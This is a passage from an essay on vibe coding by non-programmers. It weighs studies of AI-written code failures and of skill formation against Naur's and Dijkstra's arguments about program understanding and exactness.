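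Two published successes don't provide a success rate. The Zurich students averaged less than half marks, though they had all studied some computing. The evidence is clearer on where people get stuck. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study by Chou and colleagues of livestreamed vibe coding, in which non-professionals struggled to find and fix faults. One pasted 31 error messages in a row into the tool. An error message is often only a symptom, and a person who can't tell whether the latest fix has helped has little to try except pasting in the next message.

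Many faults don't produce an error message. *FlowCheck* (2026) tested three AI systems by having each build four small web apps, then add a feature, reorganize the code and change an existing feature. Every system got the same prompts, and the researchers had written down beforehand what each app should do. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system, including Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers knew what to look for at each stage, but an untrained user would have to think to check, for example, whether last week's promotional codes still work after this week's change.

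*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed people with no development background, novices and professionals. All three groups agreed to a similar extent that AI code can look correct but behave incorrectly, and that they often have to rewrite their prompts. Training doesn't seem to make vibe coding smoother, but it gives people more options when repeated prompts fail, such as reading the code.

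But people with far less than professional skill can still improve on what an agent makes alone. In *VibeJam* (2026), 13 students working with an agent made 22 websites that were better than those the same agent made alone. The agent used GPT-4.1, an old model, and had trouble with long requests that combined several steps. A newer model might need less help with a simple website.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

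Companies get experts by hiring beginners who learn on the job. If AI interferes with that learning, building software could still take skill while fewer people acquire it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes Anthropic's trial with 52 developers. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several activities at once. Randomly selected participants could use an AI assistant that could produce the complete answer to both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

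The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, Anthropic reports, which is the skill people need most for checking an agent's work. In return, the AI group saved about two minutes out of 25, a difference that chance could explain. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How participants used the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
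|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began alone, then handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix faults | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who delegated everything to AI finished about five minutes sooner than people without it and learned much less. Those who asked questions learned about as much as people without AI, or more. But each row of the table describes only a few people, who chose their own approach. Curious people may ask more questions and also score higher on quizzes, so telling everyone to ask questions might help less than the table suggests.

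The wider research on students is less alarming. Maier and colleagues also pooled 11 estimates of AI's effect on learning to program, from studies with 1,069 participants in total. The average effect on exam results was 0.14 on the Hedges' *g* scale, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so the studies show neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm. On average, students did better only where they could use AI in the exam itself. The effect there was 0.76, compared with −0.06 (interval −0.36 to 0.24) where they couldn't.

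Whether that matters depends on whether students will ever have to work without the tool or notice when it is wrong. A student who will write private scripts may lose nothing, but one who will be the payroll company's only specialist needs to recognize a wrong holiday rule even when the agent explains it convincingly.

Beginners may also lose contact with people who could teach them. In Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, the economist Manuel Hoffmann says open-source developers with AI have less need to interact with others: "You can do it by yourself now." Hoffmann doesn't think this is necessarily bad. But newcomers to open-source projects have long learned from experienced developers' comments on their code, and an agent's comments may be a worse substitute for beginners than for people who know enough to dispute them.

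### Naur on the understanding behind a program

In the 1985 essay "Programming as Theory Building", the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program includes its builders' understanding of it, which he called a theory, as well as its code and documents. Builders who have this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, why they built it that way, and where a new requirement would fit. Naur wrote that a program dies when the people with this understanding leave. It may still run, but nobody can change it intelligently.

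Naur's main example was a compiler. A second team took it over to extend it and received the full code, the documentation and advice from the original team. The new team's proposals often ignored what the existing design could already do and added patches that would have spoiled it. The original team saw this at once and found simple solutions within the design. If Naur was right, a vibe coder's program is already dead when it is released, because no person has ever understood it.

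The experiment with the web game offers some support. Afterward, students who had used the agent did much worse on questions about their own code than those who had used the chatbot. When the students then had to add features without the agent, the agent group did slightly better, apparently because it started from better code. But when Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot group did better. At the Brazilian bank, the most common cause of rework was undocumented rules about how the older systems exchanged information. The engineer's knowledge of the bank served as the check that colleagues would otherwise have provided.

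One objection is that the vibe coder still has the agent, which Balepur and colleagues took away. An agent can reread a whole codebase in minutes, explain any part of it and make the next change. If it does this well enough, it has the abilities that Naur took as signs of a builder's understanding, at least of the code. It can work out what a function does and often guess why. It can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down, such as the nurse's reasons for the flu bookings, and Naur counts the connection to the outside world as part of the theory too. But someone who isn't a programmer, such as the nurse, could supply that connection.

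An agent's explanations may also give users some of the understanding they lack, but the evidence conflicts. In the Trio trial, the people who had the AI write code and then asked about it scored highest. In the game experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the codebase understood it no better than those who pasted in the instructions. Perhaps they asked because they were already lost. An explanation probably helps only readers who work through it, and many students who used the agent saw no reason to, since they could see the game running.

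The other objection is that people no longer need to keep a program alive. Naur advised discarding a dead program and having a new team solve the problem from scratch. That used to take a lot of work, and with agents it now takes little. Starting over is plainly the best policy for the choir treasurer's script. A new payroll system, though, would have to reproduce every rule the old one had accumulated, and somebody would have to know what those rules were.

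### Dijkstra on the need to be exact

In a short essay from the late 1970s, "On the Foolishness of 'Natural Language Programming'", the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the idea of programming in ordinary language. He thought programming languages were a help, though people tend to see them as an obstacle. A formal notation, he argued, rules out many kinds of nonsense, while ordinary language makes it easy to be vague without anyone noticing. Without the notation, programmers would still need to be exact but would lose the best tool for it.

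A clinic might ask for software that will "let patients cancel up to a day before". For an appointment at nine on Monday morning, the deadline could be nine on Sunday morning, the end of Sunday, or Friday afternoon, the last time anyone is at the front desk to refill the slot. A programmer writing the rule in code has to pick one. A vibe coder may not realize there is a choice, in which case the agent will make it.

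Part of Dijkstra's argument no longer holds. People now get working programs from ordinary prose, in Romanian as well as English, and they often don't need to be exact because the agent makes sensible choices. The receptionist doesn't care how the page stores a date. Users can also correct a program after seeing it run, which is much easier than describing it perfectly in advance. This works for anything visible, such as a button in the wrong place, but less well for the cancellation rule, which would cause trouble only on certain Mondays.

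The part about exactness has held up better. In the Zurich study, an expert graded the students' prompts for coherence, suitable detail and clear instructions, without knowing how the applications had turned out. These grades correlated with the quality of the applications at 0.48, more strongly than either computing knowledge or writing skill did. Clear prompts also accounted for about half of the link between writing skill and good results. Exactness helped, but it didn't require a formal notation, and people can learn to write clearly without learning to program.

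Agents that question the user could weaken both arguments further. Before writing the booking page, an agent could ask when the cancellation deadline falls for a Monday appointment and whether two patients may share a slot. The receptionist could then answer without having to notice that the request was vague, and the agent could save the answers for later agents. For small programs, this might remove most of the need for training.

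It would work less well where the user doesn't know the answer or doesn't see what follows from it. The receptionist, asked in June whether two patients can share a slot, may forget the flu vaccinations and say no. An experienced analyst would ask about unusual times of year, or spend a morning at the front desk and talk to the nurse. An agent can also learn to ask about unusual times of year, but it will get a useful answer only if the clinic puts the question to the person who knows. If the nurse and the front desk want different rules, somebody with the authority to choose between them has to do so.
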